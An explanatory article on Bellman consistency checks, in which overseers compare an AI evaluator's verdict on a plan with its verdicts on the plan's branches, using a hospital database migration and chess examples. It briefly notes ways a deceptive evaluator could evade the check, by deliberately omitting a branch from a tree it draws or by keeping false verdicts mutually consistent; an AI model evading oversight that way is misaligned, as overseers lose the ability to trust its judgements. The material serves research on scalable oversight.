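# Checking an evaluator's verdict on a plan against its own verdicts on the plan's steps and outcomes

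## Evaluators, plans and the idea of Bellman consistency

A Bellman consistency check tests an AI system that judges plans. It compares the system's judgement of a whole plan with its judgements of the situations the plan leads to. Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new database. One AI system drafts a plan with several hundred steps, and a second gives the plan a 0.9 chance of finishing with no records lost. The hospital's staff can't confirm that figure, because the plan involves software that none of them wrote and working through every step would take longer than the move itself. But they can ask the second AI more questions. An early step is a trial copy of a tenth of the records, so they can ask for the plan's chance of success if the trial copy is clean, and if it has corrupted entries. Those two answers, together with how often trial copies come out clean, determine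 what the AI's answer about the whole plan should be. If it should be 0.8 and the AI gave 0.9, at least one of the AI's answers is wrong, and the staff can tell this without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

The *evaluator* is the AI that judges plans and situations. Its *verdict* is the number it gives to a plan or situation, usually a probability of success, as here, or an expected value such as money saved or points won. The *ground truth* is the correct verdict, which the overseer (whoever relies on the evaluator) does not have. The plan's outcome gives only limited evidence of the ground truth. If the hospital carries out the plan and loses nothing, the true chance of success could have been 0.9 or 0.6.

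### Plan trees and where they stop

We can draw the plan as a *plan tree*. Each node is a situation, with the starting situation at the root, and the branches are the actions and possible outcomes that lead from one situation to the next. A *child* is a node directly below another node, its *parent*. In the hospital's tree, the root has two children, "clean trial copy" and "corrupted trial copy", each with children of its own.

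A complete tree would run to the end of the plan, where success or failure is a fact and nobody needs an evaluator. Real trees almost never get that far, because the number of paths multiplies at every step. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) puts the number of legal moves in a typical chess position at about 30, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. A machine that worked through one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the general formula of about b^d sequences, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of the game. It puts b at 35 and d at 80 for chess. For Go, it puts them at 250 and 150, which gives roughly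 10^360 sequences.

Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the positions there with a rough formula. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program then works these scores back to the root, assuming that each side picks its best move. Silver and colleagues' Go program, AlphaGo, also limits how far ahead it searches, but it scores positions with a neural network instead of a hand-written formula. The network takes in a position and predicts the result of the game as a single number. It was trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0. Shannon's formula and AlphaGo's network are both evaluators, and so is a language model that answers the hospital's questions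 in words.

The nodes at which the tree stops are its *frontier*. Above the frontier, the overseer can compare the evaluator's verdict on a node with its verdicts on that node's children. Frontier nodes have no children in the tree, so the overseer must either trust the verdicts on them or find other evidence for those verdicts.

### The Bellman equation

The rule for comparing a parent with its children carries the name of Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. Dynamic programming is a way of solving a long decision problem by splitting it into the present step and everything that remains afterwards. For a fixed way of acting, the equation is

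V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

In words, the value of a situation equals the reward expected from the next step plus the expected value of the situation that follows, discounted for delay. The present situation is s, the next one is s′ (read "s prime"), and V(s) is the true value of being in s. The reward r comes from the step itself and is negative if the step brings a loss. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. E stands for the expected value, which is the sum of the results for each possible next situation, each multiplied by its probability. If γ is 0.9, a step that loses 2 units and leads for certain to a situation worth 10 has the value −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

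True values obey this equation for a reason that has nothing to do with the subject of the plan. Suppose a course of events brings in the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Its total discounted worth is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)

The bracket on the right is the total worth of the same course of events counted from one step later. Averaging both sides over everything that might happen gives the Bellman equation. The equation follows from how worth is added up, so it holds for chess, for databases and for plans that no human could follow. An overseer can therefore apply it with no knowledge of the field, provided that the verdicts on parent and child concern the same plan. The comparison is meaningless if, for example, the parent's verdict is based on the assumption that the hospital will give up after a corrupted trial copy and the child's on the assumption that it will continue.

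When verdicts are probabilities of success the equation becomes simpler. Let the reward be 1 if the plan succeeds at the end and 0 in every other case, and set γ to 1, since a late success counts as much as an early one. The value of a situation is then its chance of success, and the equation reduces to an average of the children's chances, weighted by how likely each child is. Suppose the hospital knows from past projects that 80% of trial copies come out clean. The evaluator gives 0.95 to the clean branch and 0.70 to the corrupted one. The verdict on the whole plan should then be

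0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90

which is what the evaluator gave.

### Consistency gap and value error

Now change one number. The evaluator still gives 0.90 to the plan and 0.95 to the clean branch, but only 0.20 to the corrupted one. The children now imply 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80. The *consistency gap* is the parent's verdict minus the verdict its children imply, here 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, call it the Bellman error. The *value error* is something else: the verdict minus the ground truth. With U(s) for the evaluator's verdict and V(s) for the true value, the definitions are

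consistency gap = U(s) − E[r + γU(s′)]

value error = U(s) − V(s)

The overseer can compute the consistency gap from the evaluator's own verdicts, the rewards and the branch probabilities, but can't compute the value error without V(s), which it doesn't know. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) defines both quantities for pairs of a situation and an action. It describes the value error as "often unmeasurable" and the Bellman error as its measurable stand-in.

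The hospital example shows how rough a proxy it is. The table lists three possibilities for the truth, each with the same three verdicts (0.90 for the plan, 0.95 for the clean branch, 0.20 for the corrupted branch) and the same gap of 0.10.

| True chance after a clean copy | True chance after a corrupted copy | True chance for the whole plan | Value error of the 0.90 verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 too high |
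| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 too high |

In the top row, the evaluator misjudged the plan. In the middle row, it judged the plan correctly but rated the corrupted branch far too low. In the bottom row, all three verdicts are too high, and the errors partly cancel, so a large error produces only a small gap. The overseer cannot tell from the gap alone which row is the true one.

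Fujimoto and colleagues restate a standard result that the Bellman error is zero for every pair of a situation and an action if and only if the value error is zero for every pair. This result applies to all pairs in the whole problem, including everything that could happen up to its end, but a plan tree with a frontier covers only part of the problem.

A gap does show that something is wrong, sometimes very plainly. Shannon warned against using his scoring formula in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Suppose material is level, White captures Black's queen, and Black is about to take White's queen in return. The formula puts White nine points ahead after White's capture (the parent position) and scores the sides level after Black's reply (the child position), so the gap is nine points. Someone who knows the rules of chess but has no skill at it could find that fault. Shannon's remedy was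 to extend each line of play until the position is quiet before applying the formula.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general way to find a model's errors, which is to ask it several questions whose true answers must be related in a known way and check whether its own answers are related in that way. In the paper's example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team wins without doing so. If the forecaster gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever happens at the tournament. A single violation proves an error, but passing any number of checks doesn't rule out a violation elsewhere. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that hold without exception, so that every violation would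 be a real mistake, and accepted that they would miss some mistakes this way.

### Why overseers want such a check

This kind of check is useful only when people can't tell whether a verdict is right by looking at the plan, because they lack the skill or the time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how autonomous AI systems fail, notes that an AI agent may work outside its reviewer's expertise or act faster than a person can review. Research on this problem is called *scalable oversight*, and its definitions differ in which shortage they stress. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. Dario Amodei and others had earlier, in 2016, defined it in terms of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight.

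Human reviewers are already short of time, at least in software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line. They expect the volume of work to overwhelm human review long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research and stop the work if those people cannot explain it. They consider approval without understanding meaningless. This is a fair objection to treating a passed consistency check as approval, since passing the check doesn't help anyone understand the plan. The objection is weaker against using the check to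 decide where people should look. A reviewer who has an hour for a plan of several hundred steps does better to examine the places where the evaluator's verdicts disagree with one another.

When the evaluator lacks skill, a gap between its verdicts is harder to act on, because the overseer learns that one of them is wrong but may be unable to tell which. The gap is still a reason to hold off acting on any of them.

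Other proposals for scalable oversight also break a hard judgement into parts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two of them, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, as ways of splitting a hard evaluation into simpler problems that humans can supervise and then recombine. That works only if the parts are simple enough for a human to judge. Process reward models, which score the separate steps of a piece of reasoning, have a similar limit. The evidence in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* suggests that they do best where each step has a verifiable answer, which open-ended work by AI agents often lacks. A Bellman consistency check doesn't need such answers, because it compares the evaluator's verdicts with one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight as research into how less capable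 systems might oversee more capable ones. The Bellman check is close to the extreme case, since the comparison takes only simple arithmetic once the verdicts and probabilities are known. The same document warns that developers could use scalable oversight methods to build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor.

There is some evidence that questioning a model for consistency helps in practice. Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable AI assistant and two sets of questions that they could not answer well alone. One set required specialist knowledge, and the other was about stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each question. Participants could question the assistant however they liked, including by asking the same thing in different ways. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than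 they had unaided. However, the study had results from only four people on each set, and it did not measure the effect of consistency questions separately from other tactics. Bowman and colleagues also say that accepting only consistent answers is not guaranteed to work.

It remains unclear whether the check catches errors that humans could not have seen for themselves, and whether it catches deception. These questions need different kinds of evidence. There is some reason for optimism about the first, because the Bellman equation is as easy to apply to a verdict far beyond human skill as to a simple one. On the second, Bowman and colleagues say that scalable oversight must handle models that deliberately mislead their overseers, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might expose a lying model, assuming that honest answers are easier to keep consistent than dishonest ones.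 Much depends on that assumption, because an evaluator whose false verdicts are all consistent with one another will pass the check.

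## Writing the rule that links a plan's verdict to the verdicts on its parts

The hospital's trial copy had two possible outcomes, so the right verdict on the plan was an average of the verdicts on those outcomes. An average is the wrong rule for a choice between two suppliers or a series of steps that must all work. For each kind of node, the overseer therefore needs a *linking rule*, the equation or inequality that true verdicts on a parent and its children must satisfy. An overseer who uses the wrong rule will find faults in a correct evaluator and may pass a mistaken one.

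### The general form of a rule

Fluri and colleagues write all their consistency rules in one form. A model f receives an input x and returns an answer f(x). The input also has a true answer, which may be unknown to everyone. A rule connects a relation P among several inputs with a relation Q among their answers: whenever P holds among the inputs, Q must hold among the true answers. The model is consistent with the rule if its own answers satisfy Q as well:

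P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

The arrow means "implies". One of their rules concerns the men's 100 metres world record. The inputs are two questions, each about what the record will be in a different year. P is the relation "the second year is later than the first", and Q is "the second time is no slower than the first". If a model predicts 9.50 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 for 2035, its answers break Q. The true answers can't break Q, so at least one of the model's answers is false. A person can see this without knowing the future records, because P and Q are both easy to check. In a plan tree, P is the relation "these nodes are a parent and its children", and Q is the linking rule.

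The proof works only if P holds. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested language models' forecasts against ten rules of this kind. A language model wrote the groups of related questions, and another model call rejected any group that lacked the intended structure, such as a question paired with a supposed negation that didn't negate it. A plan tree needs the same check before anyone interprets the gaps between its verdicts.

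Fluri and colleagues prefer rules without exceptions, which they call "hard" rules. This preference matters most when the evaluator knows more than the overseer. Take the rule of thumb that a plan is more likely to succeed with a rehearsal than without one. If the evaluator gives the plan with the rehearsal a lower verdict, it may be wrong, or it may have noticed that the rehearsal would lock tables that the night staff need. The overseer can't tell which, and a well-informed evaluator should depart from a rule of thumb when an exception applies. A hard rule has no exceptions, so a violation always shows that at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

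Fluri and colleagues expect that testers may still have to accept softer rules as models improve and violations become rare, and that people or trusted models would then examine each violation. Their own rules were not perfectly hard in practice either, because they used a language model to write some of the reworded questions. They checked these by hand but concede that a few may describe a slightly different event from the original.

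### Chance, choice and forced steps

At a *chance node*, something outside the plan's control decides which child comes next. If there are k possible children with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the rule is

V(s) = p₁V(s₁) + p₂V(s₂) + … + pₖV(sₖ)

To see why, imagine 1,000 runs of the hospital's plan. In 800 the trial copy is clean, and 95% of those succeed, which makes 760. In the other 200 it is corrupted, and 70% of those succeed, which makes 140. So 900 of the 1,000 runs succeed. This total is correct because each run falls under exactly one child. The rule fails if the children overlap or leave out a possibility.

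The hospital knew its branch probabilities from past projects. An overseer without such records has to ask the evaluator for these probabilities too, and a gap can then come from a wrong branch probability or a wrong verdict. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests language models in this way. In one set of problems, an inspection log describes a faulty machine, and the fault has one of three possible causes. The model gives the overall probability of some event, the probability of each cause, and the probability of the event under each cause. Each of these seven questions goes in a separate call so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

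A weaker form of the rule needs no branch probabilities, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If a plan is rated 0.97 and its children are rated 0.95 and 0.20, the verdicts are inconsistent however likely each child is. The rule can also be weakened to handle an incomplete list of children. Suppose the hospital's tree gives clean copies a probability of 0.75 and corrupted ones 0.15, and leaves the remaining 0.10 unexplained. The listed branches contribute 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70, or about 0.82. The missing branches could add anything from 0 to 0.10, so any verdict on the plan between 0.82 and 0.92 passes. An evaluator that draws its own tree could exploit this by deliberately omitting a branch.

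At a *choice node*, the person or program carrying out the plan decides. Say the trial copy is corrupted, and the team can either repair the entries, with a 0.70 chance of eventual success, or start again from a backup, with 0.60. If the team will take the better option, the situation is worth 0.70. Writing V(s, a) for the value of taking action a in situation s, the rule is

V(s) = max V(s, a), taken over all available actions a

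The team can do at least as well as any option by choosing it, and it can't do better than the best one, so the parent's verdict should equal the maximum of its options' verdicts. The first half of that argument alone implies that no action may have a higher verdict than its parent, so an overseer can test one action at a time without listing them all. In a game, the rule uses the minimum instead for the opponent's moves.

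The maximum is right only if whoever acts will in fact choose the best option. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, study language models that solve problems step by step, and they use a different rule because a model doesn't always take its best step. They write π for the model's policy, meaning its fixed way of acting, and π(a|s) for the probability that it takes step a in situation s. The value of the situation is then an average over the steps the model might take:

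V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) V^π(s′)

Here s′ is the situation that follows step a, and Σ is the sum of the terms over all possible steps. If the hospital's team repairs the entries two times in three and starts again one time in three, the situation is worth about 0.67 instead of 0.70. If the plan specifies in advance that the team will start again, the situation is worth 0.60, and the verdict on repairing doesn't affect that value.

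At a *forced step*, only one child can follow. If the step also costs nothing, parent and child must have the same value:

V(s) = V(s′)

When a chess player in check has only one legal move, making it can't affect the result, so an evaluator should rate the positions before and after the move the same. Fluri and colleagues found that a superhuman chess program sometimes rates them very differently. The rule requires no probabilities and no list of options, so there is little room to dispute a violation. In ordinary plans, though, fewer steps are forced than it seems. The hospital may have no choice about asking a regulator for permission, but the regulator can refuse, so the request is a chance node.

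Fluri and colleagues also use a version of the choice rule that resembles a forced step. They let the chess program play the move it rates as strongest, then compare its evaluations before and after. The two should be close but need not be identical, because uncertainty about the result shrinks as the game goes on. They estimate that this produces a difference of about 1/N, where N is the number of single moves left in the game, and they don't count differences of that size as failures.

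### Steps that must all succeed

Many plans are a series of steps that must all work. Suppose the hospital must copy its records, convert them, test the new database and switch over. The evaluator gives the whole plan 0.80 and the four steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. Whether these verdicts are consistent depends on what the step verdicts mean.

They may be *conditional*, so that each is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded. The chance rule then settles the matter. After the first step, the plan either continues, with probability 0.95, or has failed and is worth 0. The whole plan is therefore worth 0.95 times the value of the situation after a successful copy. The same reasoning applies at each later step, and the result is a product:

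0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65

The plan's verdict of 0.80 is 0.15 too high, so the evaluator fails the check. The derivation assumes that a failed step ends the plan. If the team can repeat a failed conversion, the failure is a child with its own value, and the overseer should use the full average.

The step verdicts may instead be *unconditional*, meaning that each is the chance that a step succeeds across all runs of the plan, whatever happens to the other steps. Unconditional verdicts don't determine the chance of overall success, because they don't show whether the failures happen together. If four steps fail in 5, 10, 10 and 15 out of 100 runs, the number of failed runs depends on how much these groups overlap.

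| How the failures fall | Failed runs out of 100 | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No run contains more than one failure | 5 + 10 + 10 + 15 = 40 | 0.60 |
| The steps fail independently of one another | about 35 | 0.65 |
| Every run with an earlier failure is also one where the switch-over fails | 15 | 0.85 |

No arrangement can produce more than 40 failed runs, since overlap only reduces the number. None can produce fewer than 15, since the switch-over fails in 15 runs whatever else happens. For n steps with success chances q₁ to qₙ, the bounds are

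max(0, q₁ + … + qₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ V(plan) ≤ min(q₁, …, qₙ)

The lower bound here is 3.60 − 3 = 0.60 and the upper bound is 0.85. The verdict of 0.80 lies between them, so the evaluator passes, although it failed before on the same five numbers.

Multiplying unconditional verdicts is an easy mistake to make, and the result can be far off even when every step verdict is exactly right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so the product of the two chances is 1/4. The true chance that both succeed is 1/2 if both succeed on heads, and 0 if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

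Some working systems multiply anyway. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method for judging whether an AI agent has completed its task. A language model splits the claim of success into smaller claims, estimates a confidence for each from its own evidence, and multiplies these confidences. The product is the correct confidence only if the smaller claims are independent given that evidence. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) conditions each step's score on the earlier steps, but then takes the minimum score. That may be good enough for flagging a suspect answer, but as a rule for combining chances of success it would give the hospital's plan 0.85, which is only an upper bound on the plan's chance of success.

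An overseer should therefore ask for conditional verdicts, with questions such as "Assume the copy and the conversion have both succeeded. What is the chance that the test succeeds?" A step's ordinary success rate is not a substitute. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that a later stage can sometimes reach its target even from a faulty starting point, but at a different rate, so its overall success rate can differ from its rate after correct earlier work. Unconditional verdicts also become less useful as plans get longer. If 20 steps each have an unconditional verdict of 0.95, the plan's chance of success can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, so almost any verdict on the plan would be consistent with them. If those verdicts are conditional, the plan's chance of success is their product, about 0.36.

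The product rule also detects a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues note that such a forecaster passes several of their checks, including the one based on the weighted average. It would pass the maximum and forced-step rules too. It fails the product rule because their rule for two events requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the forecaster answers 0.5.

### Why noisy verdicts make the maximum too high

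The rules so far describe true values, but actual verdicts contain errors. If an evaluator's errors are as often too high as too low, they tend to cancel in an average, but a maximum still tends to be too high because overestimates are more likely to be the largest verdicts.

Suppose two actions are each truly worth 0.5. The evaluator rates each one 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability, and the two errors are independent, so the four combinations of errors are equally likely.

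| Verdict on action A | Verdict on action B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average of the last column is 0.55. If the evaluator gives the parent its correct value of 0.5, the expected consistency gap is −0.05, and the verdict on the parent looks too low, even though it is the only one of the three without an error. The effect grows when one choice leads to another. With two choices in a row and the same errors in the verdicts on the four final situations, the expected maximum is nearly 0.59.

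*Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) derives the general result in one line from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages. The result also follows directly from the fact that the maximum is at least as high as the verdict on A in every case. The average maximum is therefore at least as high as the average verdict on A, and the same holds for B and any other action.

Researchers know this bias well from Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action partly from its own estimate of the best action that could come next. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give its size for a simple case. If m actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the maximum is on average too high by

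ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With errors of up to 0.1, the overestimate is about 0.03 for two actions and 0.08 for ten. They also prove that the errors don't have to be random. If the estimates for equally good actions are right on average but not all exactly right, the highest one must be too high, so an evaluator that always gives the same answer to the same question has the problem too. When they compared the value estimates of a program playing Atari games with the scores it earned, the estimates were consistently too high, and in some games far too high.

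Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the bias vanishes exactly when the options that are truly best always receive the highest estimates. If the two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.5 and the errors are still 0.1, the better one always gets the higher estimate, and the expected maximum is 0.8, the correct value. Small negative gaps at choice nodes are therefore most suspect where the options are close in value.

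A common remedy is to collect two sets of verdicts, use one to pick the best action, and take that action's verdict from the other. In the example with two equal actions, this gives 0.5 on average. When the actions differ slightly, the result tends to be too low, because the first set sometimes picks the wrong action. With true values of 0.55 and 0.50 and errors of 0.1, the ordinary maximum averages about 0.59 and the two-set method about 0.54. Van Hasselt reports that for most problems of interest no method is unbiased in every case, and shows that the downward error can be larger than the upward one. If the individual verdicts are unbiased, an overseer who computes both the ordinary maximum and the two-set result gets, on average, one figure above the true value and one below it.

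The second set helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first set's. For their Atari program, van Hasselt and colleagues took the second set from an older copy of the same neural network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial solution. Asking the same language model twice probably has a similar weakness.

### Mistakes that make a rule invalid

An overseer can choose the right rule for a node and still get a meaningless gap by putting the wrong numbers into the rule. The simplest mistake is to compare verdicts on different scales. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, from the point of view of the player about to move. A position worth 0.4 before a forced move should be worth −0.4 after it, because the other player is then about to move. Someone who forgets to reverse the sign will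 report a gap of 0.8 between two verdicts that agree. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that a language model has no single probability for an answer, since the probability it gives internally to the answer's first word may not match the answer it would write. The overseer should therefore use the same method to get the parent's verdict and the children's.

Even a shared scale may be unsuitable for averaging. In Shannon's chess points, for example, a position that leads with equal probability to a level game or a nine-point lead averages 4.5 points, a lead that nearly always wins. But if a level game is won half the time and a nine-point lead almost always, the true chance of winning is only about 0.75. The average therefore has to be taken over chances of success rather than points. Potash measures gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a move from 1% to 2% then counts about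 as much as one from 33% to 50%, but he averages the probabilities first and converts only the result.

Two verdicts on the same scale can measure different things. The four step verdicts in the hospital's plan were chances that each *step* would succeed. If the overseer instead asks after each step for the chance that the *whole plan* will succeed, correct answers would be about 0.69 after the copy, 0.77 after the conversion and 0.85 after the test. Each of these already accounts for all the remaining steps, so multiplying them gives a meaningless 0.45. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents that report their confidence as they work. It chooses eventual success as the thing to predict because a long task often has many valid routes, so it isn't clear what would make a single step "correct".

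An overseer can mistakenly subtract the same cost twice. Suppose a step costs 2 and leads to a child situation worth 9 from then on. The parent is worth 7 if later rewards count in full. If the overseer asks for the project's total worth at the child, the evaluator will correctly answer 7, having already subtracted the cost. An overseer who subtracts it again gets 5 and wrongly reports a gap of 2. Sun and colleagues avoid this by setting every reward to zero until the final result, which works when success is all that matters. If costs matter too, the overseer should ask only for the value still to come.

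A harder error to notice is giving the child questions information that the parent question lacks. Say the hospital must choose between two suppliers, one of which has a hidden fault in its software, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. The plan has a 0.9 chance of success with the sound supplier and a 0.5 chance with the faulty one, so a team that has to sign today has a 0.7 chance with either. If each of the two child questions reveals which supplier is faulty and lets the team choose afterwards, the correct answer to both is 0.9. The children then average 0.9 while the parent is 0.7, although all three verdicts are correct. The remedy is to put the discovery in the tree at the point where it actually occurs. For the same reason, a verdict on the plan from Monday shouldn't be compared with a verdict on one of its steps from Tuesday if a new test log arrived overnight.

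The gap between the parent's verdict and the child's is also meaningless if the policy changes between them, as when the hospital gives up in one verdict and continues in the other. The check itself can cause such a change. Fluri and colleagues point out that a prediction may influence the outcome it predicts. If the overseer would drop a plan on finding an inconsistency, the evaluator has to account for that when it forecasts the plan's success. Several different forecasts could then each come true if announced, and Fluri and colleagues' checks don't allow for this. It helps to ask the evaluator to assume that the team carries out the plan as written.

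Some verdicts don't combine under any rule. An evaluator may call each of four steps "well designed" and the whole plan badly designed without contradicting itself, for instance if two good steps need the same server at the same time. It may also call the plan well designed despite a clumsy step that does no harm. Scoring the designs out of ten doesn't help, because no equation has to hold between the plan's true score and the steps' true scores. The overseer has to replace the question with one about an event that either happens or doesn't, such as whether the move will finish by Sunday night with no records lost.

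## Running the check: collecting verdicts, allowing for noise and following up failures

Once every node has a linking rule and every question concerns a definite event, the overseer can run the check in six steps:

1. Expand the plan into a tree, down to a chosen frontier.
2. Find a probability for each branch below a chance node.
3. Ask the evaluator for a verdict on each node.
4. Compute the consistency gap at each parent.
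5. Compare each gap with what random variation alone would produce.
6. Ask again where the gap is too large, and look for the wrong verdict.

Most of the work lies in getting verdicts that are comparable and in telling a real disagreement from chance.

### Building the tree and choosing nodes

The evaluator is a poor choice for proposing the children because it may leave out a branch, deliberately or not. It may also do better on questions it wrote itself, as Fluri and colleagues warn after using GPT-4 to write some of the questions they tested it on. A failure on such a question still counts, but a pass is weaker evidence. The hospital would do better to take its branches from another model or from records of past database moves, and to add a last child for "anything else".

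The branches should also be relevant to the plan. When Paleka and colleagues combined forecasting questions, they had a language model score 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. They wanted to avoid questions such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. Irrelevant branches also make the check too easy to pass. If the hospital's tree branches on the weather, both children should get nearly the same verdict as the parent, so an evaluator that ignores the condition passes.

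The main limit on depth is the number of verdicts needed. With two children per node, a tree five levels deep has 63 nodes and one ten levels deep has 2,047. Depth also affects which errors the check can find. Suppose an evaluator overrates a plan by 0.40 at the start, and this error shrinks by 0.02 with each of 20 steps. Every parent then differs from its children by only 0.02, which is easy to miss, but the root differs from the verdicts 20 levels down by the full 0.40. The overseer should therefore compare distant levels as well as neighbouring ones. To avoid collecting verdicts on all of the million or so nodes at the twentieth level, the overseer can follow 100 random paths down the tree, taking each branch with its own probability, and average the verdicts at the ends. If those verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average will typically be off by about 0.03.

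If the tree is too large to check in full, the overseer can pick parents at random or search for the ones most likely to fail. Random choice gives an estimate of how often the evaluator is inconsistent. A search doesn't, but it finds more failures, up to nine times as many in one of Fluri and colleagues' chess experiments. Their search began with 1,000 random positions, kept those with the largest inconsistencies, and repeatedly altered and recombined them. The chess program they tested gave practically the same answer each time it evaluated the same position. If an evaluator's answers vary, a search for large gaps will also pick up gaps that arose by chance, so the overseer has to test whatever it finds with new verdicts.

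### Asking for the verdicts

Each verdict should come from a separate call, as in Potash's tests. In a single conversation, an evaluator that has given 0.90 to the hospital's plan and 0.95 to the clean branch can work out that the corrupted branch must be 0.70, and give that number even if it would otherwise have judged the branch differently. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of cases in which its forecasts for an event and the event's negation disagreed by more than 0.2 fell from 11% to 3%, but its consistency on the experiment's two other checks didn't improve.

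A separate call starts with no knowledge of the plan, so every call has to include the same background. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three language models as judges of other models' output. The most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the material a judge could see mattered more than the choice of judge. In one benchmark, the judges checked claims against source texts. Their score was the average of the share of bad claims they flagged and the share of good claims they left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. If the hospital includes its server logs in the question about the plan but not in the question about the corrupted branch, the gap between the verdicts may come only from the missing logs.

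Sending all the background every time takes a lot of compute, but a short extract may be enough. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of the source let a judge find 98% of the errors that it found with the full text. The overseer should use the same extract for the parent and its children, since choosing a new one for each node would again base their verdicts on different background. The planner's written reasoning should also be shown either with all of these questions or with none. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weaker judges accept more wrong answers when they can read the reasoning behind them, so showing the reasoning only with the parent question may raise the parent's verdict.

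### How large a gap noise can produce

Language models often give different numbers when asked the same question twice. Suppose that an evaluator's verdicts on any node have a standard deviation of 0.05 and that these random errors are independent of one another. In a sum of independent errors, the variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. For a parent whose children have known probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the standard deviation of the gap is therefore

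0.05 × √(1 + p₁² + … + pₖ²)

The 1 comes from the parent's own verdict. With two equally likely children, this is 0.05 × √1.5, or about 0.061. For the hospital, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.065. The hospital's gap of 0.10 is only about 1.5 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

Repeating the questions and averaging n verdicts on each node divides the standard deviation by √n, so nine repeats reduce 0.061 to 0.020 and the hospital's figure to about 0.022. If the gap is still 0.10 after nine repeats, it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

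The noise is larger when the evaluator also supplies the branch probabilities. Paleka and colleagues derive the extra term for two branches. An error in the branch probability changes the implied verdict by that error times the difference between the two children's verdicts. In the hospital example, the children's verdicts are 0.95 and 0.20, a difference of 0.75. If the branch probability also has a standard deviation of 0.05, the total noise for single verdicts rises from 0.065 to 0.075. If the children's verdicts were 0.80 and 0.78, the total would hardly change.

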